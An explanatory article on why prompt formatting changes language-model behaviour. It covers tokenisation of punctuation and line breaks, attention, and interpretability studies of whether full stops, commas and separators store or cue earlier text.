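# Punctuation and structural markers as retrieval cues in language models, and why prompt formatting changes model behaviour

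## How a language model takes in punctuation, line breaks and tags

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. A user supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model continues it piece by piece. A prompt's format is the way its words are laid out, including line breaks, separators, spacing, capitals, labels and markup. Human readers mostly ignore the format, but a language model's output often depends on it, which researchers call format sensitivity. One explanation is that the model stores information about the surrounding text at layout marks and uses those marks to find that text again.

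Here is one question in two formats, with ⏎ standing for a line break:

```
Question: Which city is the capital of Australia?⏎Options: Sydney, Canberra, Perth⏎Answer:
Question - Which city is the capital of Australia? | Options - Sydney, Canberra, Perth | Answer -
```

The two lines have the same words in the same order, and a person who knows the capital would answer both alike. A model might continue one with "Canberra" and the other with "Sydney", partly because it receives only a different sequence of numbers for each line, not the question they share. It is much less obvious why that difference should persist through all the later processing and affect the answer.

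### Text becomes tokens

A model works on tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks, line breaks or special symbols. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The program that cuts text into tokens, the tokeniser, usually gets its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) describes how this procedure starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and GPT-4 has 100,277. Before any merging, a splitting rule cuts the text into chunks. No merge can cross the edge of a chunk, so this rule largely determines how punctuation is tokenised.

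GPT-2's rule keeps punctuation and line breaks in separate chunks, so a full stop at the end of a line and the line break after it are always separate tokens. GPT-4's rule puts a punctuation mark and any line breaks directly after it in the same chunk, so they can merge into one token. Deleting the full stop at the end of a line can then replace a combined token with a plain line break, which has a different token number and appeared in different contexts in the training data.

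When a run of whitespace comes before a word, GPT-2's splitting rule detaches the last whitespace character from the run. If two line breaks and a space precede the word "Human", the rule detaches the space, and the two line breaks form a single token, number 628. Without the space, the rule detaches the second line break, and each line break becomes its own token, number 198. The token for the word also changes, from 5524 to 20490, because the vocabulary has separate entries for "Human" with and without a leading space. Line breaks still have more than one number in newer vocabularies. For example, *EchoRL* (2026), a training method that cuts a model's reasoning into steps at line breaks, checks for both 198 and 271.

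Adding a space to the end of a prompt can greatly change a model's output. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the beginning of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gave "one" a probability of 0.98 and completed the proverb, in which the one-eyed man is king. Adding a space to the end of the prompt added one token, number 220. The probability of "one" then fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the model continued with "ills of the world".

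The cause is the training data, where the space before a word is nearly always part of that word's token, so a separate space token followed by an ordinary word is rare. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, describe a similar case within a word. After "natural language processin", a small Llama 3 model gives the letter "g" a probability of only 0.002. In training, "processing" appeared as one token, so the fragment "processin" counts as evidence that the word is not "processing".

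Markers in program code have the same problem, because programmers write them in clusters and tokenisers merge the clusters, so "():" is one token. Across six programming languages, Xu and colleagues found that at least half of all punctuation boundaries fell inside a longer token with every tokeniser they tried except Gemma's, for which the share was roughly 16 to 33 per cent, depending on the language. They then asked models to repeat a given text in code, Chinese or German, and cut the prompt off at a boundary inside a token. Accuracy fell by 60 to 95 per cent, and larger models did no better. Sampling from all the token sequences compatible with the typed characters brought accuracy on this task back to 100 per cent.

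So a marker at the very end of a prompt can ruin an answer through tokenisation alone, even when the model doesn't have to store or find any content. People who test models have known this for some time. The lm-eval test software moves a trailing space out of the prompt and into the answer string, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes. The capital-of-Australia example doesn't have this problem, because both versions end on a complete mark with no space after it. If a model answers them differently, something else must be the cause.

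### Hidden states and the one-way rule

For each token number the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position, so one extra separator also shifts everything after it by a place. The result then passes through a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds one vector for each token, the token's hidden state, and the layer adds something to it. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the update as

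$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at layer $l$. The last term comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Only the attention term brings in anything from other tokens. After the final layer, the model turns the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every token that might come next.

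Attention lets a token draw on itself and on earlier tokens, but not on later ones. In the sentence "Ann lives in Oslo but works in Bergen.", no layer can use the word "Bergen" when processing "Oslo". At "Bergen", the model can use every word, but not the fact that the sentence ends there, since it could have continued with "twice a week". The full stop is the first token at which the whole sentence, including its ending, is available. It also has little meaning of its own to carry. This makes it a natural candidate for a summary token, which is a token whose hidden state carries information about the stretch of text before it, although the model may not store a summary there.

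### The attention formula

Each layer contains several attention heads. A head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, weighted by how well they match. It does so with three vectors that it computes from each hidden state, using matrices learned in training. The query $q_i$ of the current token encodes what would count as a match. The key $k_j$ of an earlier token encodes what there is to match, and the value $v_j$ holds what the head will copy from it. For current token $i$ and earlier token $j$ the weight is

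$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

and the head's output is the weighted sum of values

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point the same way. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores in a workable range. The exponentials and the division by their sum make up the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The sum is limited to $m \le i$ because of the one-way rule.

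An invented example shows how much a change in one key can affect what a head copies. Suppose three tokens score 3, 1 and 1 after the division by $\sqrt{d}$. Their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the head copies mostly from the first token. If a different separator changes the first token's key and lowers its score to 1, each token gets a third of the weight and the head copies a blend of all three. The value vectors are unchanged and the prompt still contains everything the model needs, but this head no longer singles out the first token.

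A structural marker is a token that organises text more than it adds content. It can enter this calculation in two ways. Its value vector can carry information that earlier layers have put there, or it can shape the keys of neighbouring tokens. For example, an early head might copy "comes right after the label Answer" into the hidden state of the next word, and a later head might match on that. In the second case, the marker supplies a retrieval cue, a feature that lets a head find a token or the content tied to it. The marker can do this without storing anything about the content.

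### Four kinds of marker

Punctuation is the most familiar kind of marker. It appears in nearly all of a model's training text, where it serves a grammatical purpose, but that purpose varies. The full stop, for example, ends sentences and also appears in abbreviations, decimals and web addresses.

List markers are bullets and item numbers, and field labels are headings such as "Options:" or "Answer:". Labels are a borderline case because they contain words with their own meaning. Replacing "Answer" with "Reply" changes wording as well as structure, while replacing the colon with a dash changes only structure. Researchers studying format have to decide which kind of change they are testing.

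A delimiter, such as a blank line or a row of hash signs, separates two stretches of text. Delimiters matter most in a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some solved examples before the real question. A delimiter's function there depends largely on how the prompt has already used it. A row of hash signs marks the end of an example because it followed each earlier one.

When a person writes to a chat assistant, software wraps each message in a fixed pattern of special tokens called the chat template. It includes a role tag that marks whether the text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the assistant. Karpathy and Turgutlu describe how developers commonly add special tokens after a model's main training. Developers append new rows to the table of token vectors, fill them with small random numbers, and train the model further on conversations. The tokeniser handles these tokens separately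 from its ordinary merging procedure. A model therefore learns full stops from general text and chat markers mostly from conversations its developers chose, and there is no strong reason to expect the two to work alike.

A line break can end a sentence, start a list item or separate two examples, and the same token number may represent it in all three cases. The information that distinguishes these uses must then come from the surrounding tokens, through attention.

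### Internal parts that respond to markers

Interpretability researchers, who study what the internal parts of a model do, have recently found parts that respond to this kind of structure. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a network often represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so that a single number in a hidden state means several things at once. One of the researchers' tools, the sparse autoencoder, converts the hidden state into a much longer vector with only a few entries active at a time, in the hope that each entry stands for one thing.

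Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, catalogued 36,864 such features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. More than a dozen respond to the ends of sentences. Feature 26417 responds to tokens that introduce or separate list items and sections, such as colons, bullets and paragraph breaks. A language model wrote these descriptions after seeing 16 text samples per feature, and some of them look wrong. Many features in a group called "Markers" are described as detecting double angle brackets, probably because the labelling prompt put those brackets around each token of interest.

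Herbst and colleagues examined larger units called experts. These are small networks that replace a layer's single feed-forward network, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. In ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, one expert in layer 4 was labelled "Newlines and indentations at the start of structured text blocks", and another in the same layer covers new lines in lists and biographies. In layer 15, one expert covers delimiters between menu items, headers and metadata, and another covers punctuation and whitespace that end a segment in either code or prose. These labels too are machine-written. The researchers tested 30 experts to see whether each made the output words its label implied more likely, and mostly they did, but all 30 belonged to a different model, OLMoE.

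Labels of this kind describe what a part of the model responds to. *WriteSAE* (2026) changes the activity of such features in the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a running memory that some newer designs use alongside attention. Amplifying fivefold features that are active at sentence boundaries cut the average number of line breaks per 400 generated tokens from 16.8 to 11.2 across 40 prompts. Amplifying them tenfold raised it to 19.0. The features therefore influence the model's line breaks, but amplifying them is not a predictable way to control the number. These results concern the layout of the output and do not establish whether such features help the model find content in a prompt.

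### The explanation as four premises

The idea that punctuation and layout work as retrieval cues is really a chain of claims:

1. Structural markers store information about the text near them.
2. Attention heads use markers to find content.
3. Changing the markers changes what the heads find, or which task or speaker the model infers.
4. The answer changes as a result.

The links can fail separately. The second does not need the first, because a colon can guide a head to the word after it while holding no information about that word. The fourth does not follow from the third, because if five heads find the same fact by different routes, a new separator may disrupt one of them without changing the answer. The third link also covers two cases. A head may miss a fact it would otherwise have copied, or the model may treat the prompt as a different sort of text, such as a web menu instead of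 an exam question, even though it can still retrieve every fact.

Other mechanisms can also produce the outcome in the fourth premise, even if the other three premises are false. A cut token at the end of the prompt does so, as in the proverb example. A shift in every token's position might also do so, as might a layout that was rare in training. If changing a separator changes the answer, that is therefore weak evidence for the chain. A causal intervention provides better evidence. In this kind of experiment, researchers change or swap the hidden states at the markers, leave the words as they are, and observe whether the output changes.

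## Whether punctuation marks store the text before them

Full stops are well placed to serve as summary tokens. Researchers use "store" for three different findings, so whether language models store sentences at full stops depends on which finding is meant.

The weakest finding is that information about the sentence is *readable* at the full stop. Researchers test this by training another program to recover the information from that token's hidden state. The program may be a probe, which is a small classifier for one property such as positive or negative tone, or a decoder that writes out the whole sentence. A stronger finding is that the information is *necessary*, meaning that the model answers worse when researchers erase it at the full stop and leave the other tokens alone. The information is *sufficient* if the model still answers correctly when they erase every other token's hidden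 state and keep only the full stop's.

Given the sentence "Ann lives in Oslo but works in Bergen.", a decoder may well recover "Bergen" from the model's representation of the full stop. But the word is still in the prompt, and if someone asks where Ann works, an attention head can copy the city directly from there. The information at the full stop would then be readable but not necessary. It might still be sufficient, if the model could answer from the full stop alone when the word was unavailable.

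### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran an early causal test on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They first found a direction in the hidden states that separates positive words from negative ones, for example by subtracting the average hidden state of negative adjectives from that of positive adjectives. The position of a token's hidden state along this direction works as a sentiment score for any token, including a comma.

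One of their tasks used a very short story in which John hates parties and Mark loves them, or the other way round. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text breaks off at "John feels very". If John hates parties, the model should continue with "nervous" rather than "excited". In Pythia-2.8b, a set of attention heads involved in this prediction attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words before it.

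To test whether the comma mattered, Tigges and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal vectors from a run on one text into a run on another, in this case a text with the characters' feelings reversed. They patched the value vectors, which hold what an attention head copies, and kept the attention weights fixed so that the heads could not shift to other tokens. Then they measured how much the gap between the scores for "excited" and "nervous" shrank. Patching whole phrases, commas included, shrank it by 75 per cent. Patching only the words shrank it by 38 per cent, and patching only the two commas shrank it by 37 per cent, about half the effect of patching whole phrases.

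The relative effect of the full stops grew with distance. The researchers put irrelevant text after each character's preference and compared the effect of patching the full stops with the effect of patching the phrases before them. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases with no extra text, 0.63 times with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 times with 18, and 1.15 times with 22. The trend is clear, although 22 tokens is short compared with most real prompts.

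They also tested real one-sentence film reviews, keeping only those that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Erasing the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62 per cent. Erasing it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82 per cent, so by this measure the commas account for nearly half of the loss (18 points of 38). Erasing random directions everywhere changed almost nothing. The commas' share is smaller on a finer measure, the gap between the output scores for "positive" and "negative". Erasing sentiment everywhere reduced that gap by 71 per cent, while erasing it only at commas reduced it by 18 per cent, about a quarter as much.

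The researchers also replaced each comma's entire hidden state with the average hidden state for commas. Accuracy fell by 19 points, hardly more than when they removed sentiment alone, so nearly all the information that mattered at the commas for this task was sentiment. The model got some of the sentiment it used from the commas and the rest from other positions in the text.

Sentiment also collected at words. When the smallest version of GPT-2 processed film reviews ending with "Conclusion: This movie is", the summary token was the last occurrence of "movie". In the party stories, some heads also wrote information into the repeated name and the word "feels", and later heads read it from there.

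Punctuation marks may store truth as well as sentiment. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) cites Marks and Tegmark (2023) for the finding that punctuation marks capture truth judgments about a sentence. But sentiment and truth are each close to a single yes-or-no value, which takes far less information to store than a whole sentence.

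### Measuring how much text a token holds

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tried to measure how much of the earlier text each token carries. They run a text through a model and collect one token's hidden states from all layers. A trained layer blends these into one vector, and a small network adjusts it. A trainable copy of the original model then receives this vector, $e_i$, and tries to reproduce the text that led up to token $i$. The token's score is

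$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens. A low score means that the copy gives the true text a high probability, so the token's hidden states contain a lot about it.

On Wikipedia passages, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores in every OPT, Phi and Llama model the researchers tried. Nouns had some of the highest. One plausible reason is that a noun's hidden state has to represent the noun, whereas a comma or an article has little meaning of its own, so its hidden state has more room for context.

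That explanation does not give the ends of sentences any special role. An article usually comes in the middle of a sentence, yet it does about as well as a punctuation mark. The measure also has two weaknesses. The copy is a language model, so it can fill in likely text from a hint about the topic. It also receives a blend of all layers, so a good score does not show where in the model the information is. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that the measure's accuracy may depend on the decoder's design and training data.

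### What happens when the marks are gone

The same researchers deleted these small tokens from test questions and measured the effect on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k, which scatters a few facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated book text and asks about them. In one condition, the researchers asked GPT-4o to delete punctuation marks and stopwords (common function words such as "the", "and" and "in") only where this would not change the meaning.

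| Deleted tokens | Points lost on MMLU | Points lost on BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| All punctuation | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Articles | 0.6 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.4 |
| All stopwords | 3.0 to 6.5 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| All stopwords and punctuation | 4.0 to 7.9 | 4.4 to 9.8 |
| Tokens chosen by GPT-4o | 1.6 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 6.1 |

The ranges run from the least to the most affected model, and the negative value is a tiny gain. The paper's abstract singles out commas, but the experiment removed all punctuation together, so it didn't measure their separate effect. Removing punctuation made little difference on MMLU, where the models scored between 36 and 43 per cent before the removal, and more on BABILong, where the model has to find a fact in a long text.

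The larger loss on long texts would be expected if punctuation stored context, but deletion has other effects that could also lower performance. It can remove meaning, since a question about where something is may depend on a word such as "in". It also produces text unlike most of the model's training data. Without full stops, a relevant fact runs into the unrelated sentence after it, and the model has to separate them by other means. A full stop could help the model separate them without storing any information about the fact.

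The GPT-4o condition partly addresses the concern that deletion changes the meaning, but not the concern that it makes the text unusual. On BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 32.2 per cent without any stopwords or punctuation, and only 30.8 per cent after GPT-4o's more selective deletions. For Mistral-7B the scores were nearly equal, at 31.4 and 31.2 per cent. These results fit poorly with the idea that each deleted token takes some stored context with it, because deleting fewer tokens should then have lowered the scores less. A better test of storage leaves the marks in the text and changes only their hidden states, as Tigges and colleagues did with commas.

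### Rebuilding a sentence from its full stop

McCoy and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that full stops contain more than the gist of a sentence. They studied seven open models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They ran short texts through each model and saved the hidden state of the final full stop at five layers, from the first to the last. For each model and layer, they trained a separate decoder, a six-layer language model, to reconstruct the preceding text from that vector alone.

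The texts came in three kinds:

- lists of three to five different nouns, drawn from a vocabulary of 300, such as "lion, trouble, kindness";
- simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", built from 80 nouns and 16 verbs;
- complex sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer".

The researchers tested each decoder on texts that were not in its training data and counted an answer as correct only if every word was correct and in the right place. The decoders for every model and layer made no errors on simple sentences. Accuracy was typically above 85 per cent on lists and above 50 per cent on complex sentences.

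The perfect score on simple sentences is the least impressive of these results, because only 102,400 sentences are possible. About 17 yes-or-no answers can identify one, and the smallest hidden state in the study has 1,600 numbers. The decoding worked even at the first layer, where the full stop had been through attention only once. Lists are a harder test, because five different nouns from a vocabulary of 300 can form more than two trillion ordered lists. Most lists were recovered exactly, which means that the full stop holds specific words and their order. The decoding experiment covered only full stops, so it does not establish that they hold more information than the tokens around them.

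### How one vector can hold an ordered list

If a model stored "lion, trouble, kindness" by adding the vectors for the three words, it would lose their order, because "trouble, lion, kindness" gives the same total. McCoy and colleagues argue that models preserve order by combining each item, the *filler*, with its position, the *role*.

A small invented example shows how this works. Let the fillers be lion = (2, 1), trouble = (0, 3) and kindness = (1, 1). Let the roles be first = (1, 0, 0), second = (0, 1, 0) and third = (0, 0, 1). The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in a filler by every number in its role and arranges the results in a grid. Adding the three grids gives

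$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\text{first} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\otimes\text{second} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\text{third} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\1&3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the grid by the role "second" returns (0, 3), the vector for "trouble". Swapping "lion" and "trouble" also swaps the first two columns, so the two lists have different grids.

With these tidy roles, each word simply has its own column. Real role vectors would have many non-zero numbers, so each word would be spread over the whole grid, but multiplication could still recover it as long as the roles were different enough. The full formula for a hidden state $h$ is

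$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the filler and role vectors. The learned matrix $W$ and vector $b$ turn the grid into a vector of the size that the model uses.

The researchers fitted this formula to the hidden states of full stops, then gave its output to the same decoders in place of the real hidden states. The formula worked best with roles based on a word's position counted from both ends. In the three-word list, for instance, "lion" has no words before it and two after it. On lists, the decoders did about as well with the formula's output as with the real hidden states. Roles based on the preceding word did much worse, even though there were 301 of them and only 12 based on position from both ends, so the better fit is not just a result of having more numbers to adjust.

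The decoder rebuilt more complex sentences from the formula's versions of the hidden states than from the real ones. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, it rebuilt 96 per cent from the formula's versions and 71 per cent from the real states. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real hidden states contain a noisy form of the formula's structure. Roles based on word order also worked better than roles based on grammar, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence, so the full stop seems to store a sentence mainly as a sequence of words.

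### Whether the model uses what a decoder can read

A decoder can learn to recover information that the original model never uses. The researchers trained each decoder on roughly 80,000 to 200,000 examples, and the model's own attention heads may not extract the same information. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and for their next experiments they had GPT-OSS-20b itself do six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three sentence transformations, such as changing a sentence to the passive.

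Replacing the hidden states of all the varying input tokens, at every layer, with versions from a filler-role formula lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by at most 2.4 points on any task. The best version of the formula, in which each token encodes itself and everything before it, worked better than versions in which each token encodes only itself. This suggests that GPT-OSS stores information about earlier text at later tokens and uses it. But the finding applies to tokens in general, including ordinary words, and not specifically to punctuation.

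The researchers then edited parts of the structure. To change a word, they subtracted the formula's vector for the old word in its position and added the vector for the new one. Changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, for example, should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. They could also change a word's role, for example by moving "clever" from the object to the subject so that GPT-OSS treated "The spy helped the clever poet" as "The clever spy helped the poet". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

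Most of these edits changed many tokens at once, since the formula places traces of each word in all later tokens. When the researchers edited only the target word's own token, edits to the word still worked almost as well, but edits to position worked much less well. McCoy and colleagues infer that a word's identity is mostly local to its own token, while information about structure is spread over several tokens.

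This result gives little support to the idea that models fetch words from a summary at the full stop. Editing the original word is nearly enough to change the answer, so copies elsewhere do not seem to matter much. But later tokens may have taken up the new word from the edited token as the model continued its calculation, in which case the result would be weak evidence about how much copies matter. The weaker results for changes of position make it unlikely that a single token holds all the structure that GPT-OSS relies on.

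### Erasing punctuation layer by layer

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, tested necessity and sufficiency directly. They used RuleTaker, a collection of small reasoning puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Each answer is true, false or unknown. They trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), a DeepSeek coding model (1.3 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on the puzzles until each got at least 93 per cent right.

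The necessity test set the hidden states of all full stops and the question mark to zero at a given layer and left the rest unchanged. The sufficiency test kept the punctuation and set everything else to zero. In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers. In DeepSeek, it was both in only the first layer. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but necessary in none of them.

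Much of the GPT-2 evidence for summary tokens comes from the question mark, which passed both tests without the full stops in layer 4 and in the last five layers. The question mark comes at or near the end of the prompt, and a language model computes its answer from the last hidden state. In the final layers, that state must contain nearly everything the answer depends on, whether the token is a question mark or a word. These results may therefore reflect the question mark's position more than the fact that it is punctuation.

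In layers 0 to 4, full stops were necessary but not sufficient on their own. Accuracy was also high when the researchers kept only the full stops in layer 7. This is hard to explain, because the full stops in the puzzle come before the question and so, under the one-way rule, cannot contain any information about it. Either some prompts had another full stop after the question, or the trained model could often give the right label without knowing the question.

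Setting a hidden state to zero also has side effects. In layer 4, GPT-2 did well when Chauhan and colleagues erased every token except the question mark, but badly when they erased only the full stops. They suspected that the other tokens diluted the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, erased the full stops and restored a growing share of the remaining tokens, from one in fifteen to four in five. Accuracy fell as the share rose. A zeroed token is still in the sequence, and the model was never trained on a mixture of zeroed and intact hidden states. A drop in accuracy after erasing full stops may therefore come partly from this disturbance, as well as from the loss of stored information.

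In another experiment, they swapped hidden states instead of zeroing them. They took the hidden state of the full stop after "Ben is purple" and used it to replace the one after "Dave is nice". Then they asked the model whether Ben was purple. An answer of "true" would mean that the fact had moved with the full stop. In DeepSeek, the swap produced the intended answer slightly more than 20 per cent of the time in early layers, about 60 per cent in layer 4, and about 20 per cent in later layers. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping only the words of the sentence ceased to work at around layer 4. This is what one would expect if the early layers copied the fact from the words into the full stop. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect.

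Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with shorter context windows, which can process less text at once, depend more on compressing it early. GPT-2 has the shortest window, at about 1,000 tokens, but the comparison between DeepSeek and Gemma counts against this explanation. DeepSeek depended more on punctuation than Gemma, although its window is 16,000 tokens and Gemma's is 8,000. The models also differ in size, design and training, and only GPT-2 had all its parameters retrained on the puzzles. With one model of each kind, the results can't be attributed to any single difference.

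### How stored information can be readable but unneeded

Both studies tested a Gemma model. McCoy and colleagues could read sentences from the full stops of Gemma-3-27b, while Chauhan and colleagues found little sign that Gemma 2 depended on its full stops. The models and tasks differed, but both results could be true of a single model.

One reason is that a language model predicts the next token at every position, including at a full stop. Predicting a sensible start to the next sentence requires information about the one that just ended. The hidden state at the full stop would therefore contain a good deal of information about that sentence, even if no later token retrieved it.

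Attention also keeps the original words available, as with "Bergen", so a second copy at the full stop is redundant. This would explain why information is easy to read at full stops but erasing it there often has little effect. The model could still use the redundant copy regularly. When researchers erase one source of information, other parts of a network sometimes compensate, so the test underestimates how much the model normally uses that source. Tigges and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed in their story experiment for a similar reason.

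A model is more likely to need a summary when no single earlier word contains the answer. A city's name appears in one place, but the tone of a clause depends on several words, including any negation. If the model works out the tone once and stores it at the comma, later heads don't have to combine the words again. The film reviews fit this account, since erasing sentiment at the commas reduced accuracy even though every word of the review was still there.

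### Adding boundary markers

If models use the ends of sentences to organise text, making those ends more obvious might improve their answers. Liu, Li and Xu (2026) tested this in *Think in Sentences* by adding the marker `<seg>` after every sentence in the question and in the solved examples of a few-shot prompt. The model then continued the pattern in its own answer. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. GSM8k contains school maths problems, MATH contains harder ones, and DROP contains questions that require combining facts from a passage.

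| Model | MMLU | GSM8k | MATH | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | +5.5 | +7.7 | +1.0 | +12.5 |
| Llama3-8B | +4.4 | +2.5 | −0.3 | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.2 | +1.8 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +4.0 |

Fourteen of the sixteen results are gains, and most of the large ones are in the two small models. To test whether placement mattered, Liu and colleagues inserted the same number of markers at random positions. Random placement helped a little, but much less than placing the markers at the ends of sentences. Inserting a marker every 4 or 8 tokens made answers worse. Among fixed distances, 32 to 64 tokens worked best, about the length of a typical sentence in the tests.

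The choice of marker mattered too. Only bracketed markers and a row of four hash signs improved results on all three benchmarks in this comparison. The plain words "and" and "seg" often lowered results. Extra full stops and line breaks had mixed effects, so the benefit does not come just from more punctuation. A marker that never occurs inside a sentence is a clearer sign of a boundary than a full stop, which has other uses.

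Later tokens attended more to the new markers than to ordinary punctuation. This is weak evidence of storage, because some tokens (attention sinks) receive a lot of attention whatever their meaning. Liu and colleagues did not erase or swap the markers' hidden states. The markers might store summaries, but they might also help by separating facts more clearly or giving the model more tokens to compute with.

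A second experiment is relevant to that last possibility. The researchers trained three versions of Llama3-8B on the same instructions, one with ordinary text, one with a marker after each sentence, and one with ten meaningless "pause" tokens that mark no boundary. The version with sentence markers beat the ordinary one on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 6.5 points. On MMLU, it did better only when it wrote out its reasoning first. It scored 0.7 points below the ordinary version when the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the answer options directly.

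Pause tokens did better than sentence markers on GSM8k, MATH and DROP, but worse on MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro and a set of graduate-level science questions. In the prompting experiment, sentence markers had produced their largest gains on DROP. Here, the version with pause tokens scored 56.0 per cent on DROP, compared with 54.3 for the version with sentence markers and 48.5 for the ordinary version. Much of the benefit on DROP may therefore come from extra tokens rather than from marking where sentences end.

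## Why attention to punctuation does not prove that it is used

Attention weights are easy to read off a model and often show heavy attention to punctuation, but this does not prove that the model retrieves information from those marks. They may be attention sinks, which are tokens that receive heavy attention whatever their meaning. A summary token is defined by the information it holds, so a full stop can be a sink, a summary token, both or neither.

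The first token of a prompt is usually the strongest sink. Under the one-way rule, it can attend only to itself, so its hidden state does not depend on the text after it. A head that puts 90 per cent of its weight on the first token therefore gets no information about the rest of the prompt from that token. A full stop in the middle of a prompt can attend to earlier text, so it might hold a summary of that text, but the attention weight alone is not enough to tell whether it does.

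### Separators and full stops in BERT

Researchers noticed the problem in BERT, an older language model that fills in hidden words and whose tokens can attend in both directions. BERT's input starts with an opening token, and a separator token follows each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention of all 144 heads on 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia text, each containing two passages and at most 128 tokens.

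Heads in the early layers attended heavily to the opening token, heads in the middle layers to the separators, and heads in the deep layers to full stops and commas. Often more than half of a head's attention went to these tokens. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received over half of all attention. If attention had been spread evenly, two separators among 128 tokens would have received about 1/64 of it.

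Clark and colleagues found that heads with a recognisable function attended to the separator when that function did not apply. In one head in layer 8, for example, the objects of verbs attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. The researchers suggested that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. The results did not fit another explanation, that the separator collects information about its passage for other heads to read. If it did, heads at the separator should attend broadly over the passage, but more than 90 per cent of their attention went to the separators themselves.

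Clark and colleagues then estimated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's predictions. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, they estimated that changing that attention would have very little effect. This fits their suggestion, but only for the separator. Full stops and commas attract attention in different layers, and the paper did not show that heads use them in the same way as the separator.

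### Weight and contribution

A token's contribution to an attention head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. If a head gives a comma a weight of 0.6 and the comma's value vector has length 0.1, the comma adds a vector of length 0.06 to the output. A noun with a weight of only 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.2, which is more than three times as long.

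Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in 2020 on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) reports that they found only small contributions from separators and punctuation. This result makes it less likely that punctuation matters but does not rule it out, because a short vector could still matter if later layers respond strongly to its direction.

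Even long contributions can cancel each other. If a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries, there is always some combination of the value vectors that adds up to zero. Sun and Marasović use this fact to remove the part of attention that cannot affect a head's output. They write the table of attention weights $A$ as two parts,

$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel}V = 0,$$

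where $V$ contains the value vectors, one per row. The output $AV$ is then equal to $A^{\perp}V$, and $A^{\perp}$ is the *effective attention*.

Suppose three tokens have values that are single numbers, 0, 1 and 1, and attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The output is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4. The effective attention weights are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, which give the same output. The first token's effective weight is zero because its value is zero. The other two tokens have equal effective weights because their values are the same, so moving weight between them would not change the output.

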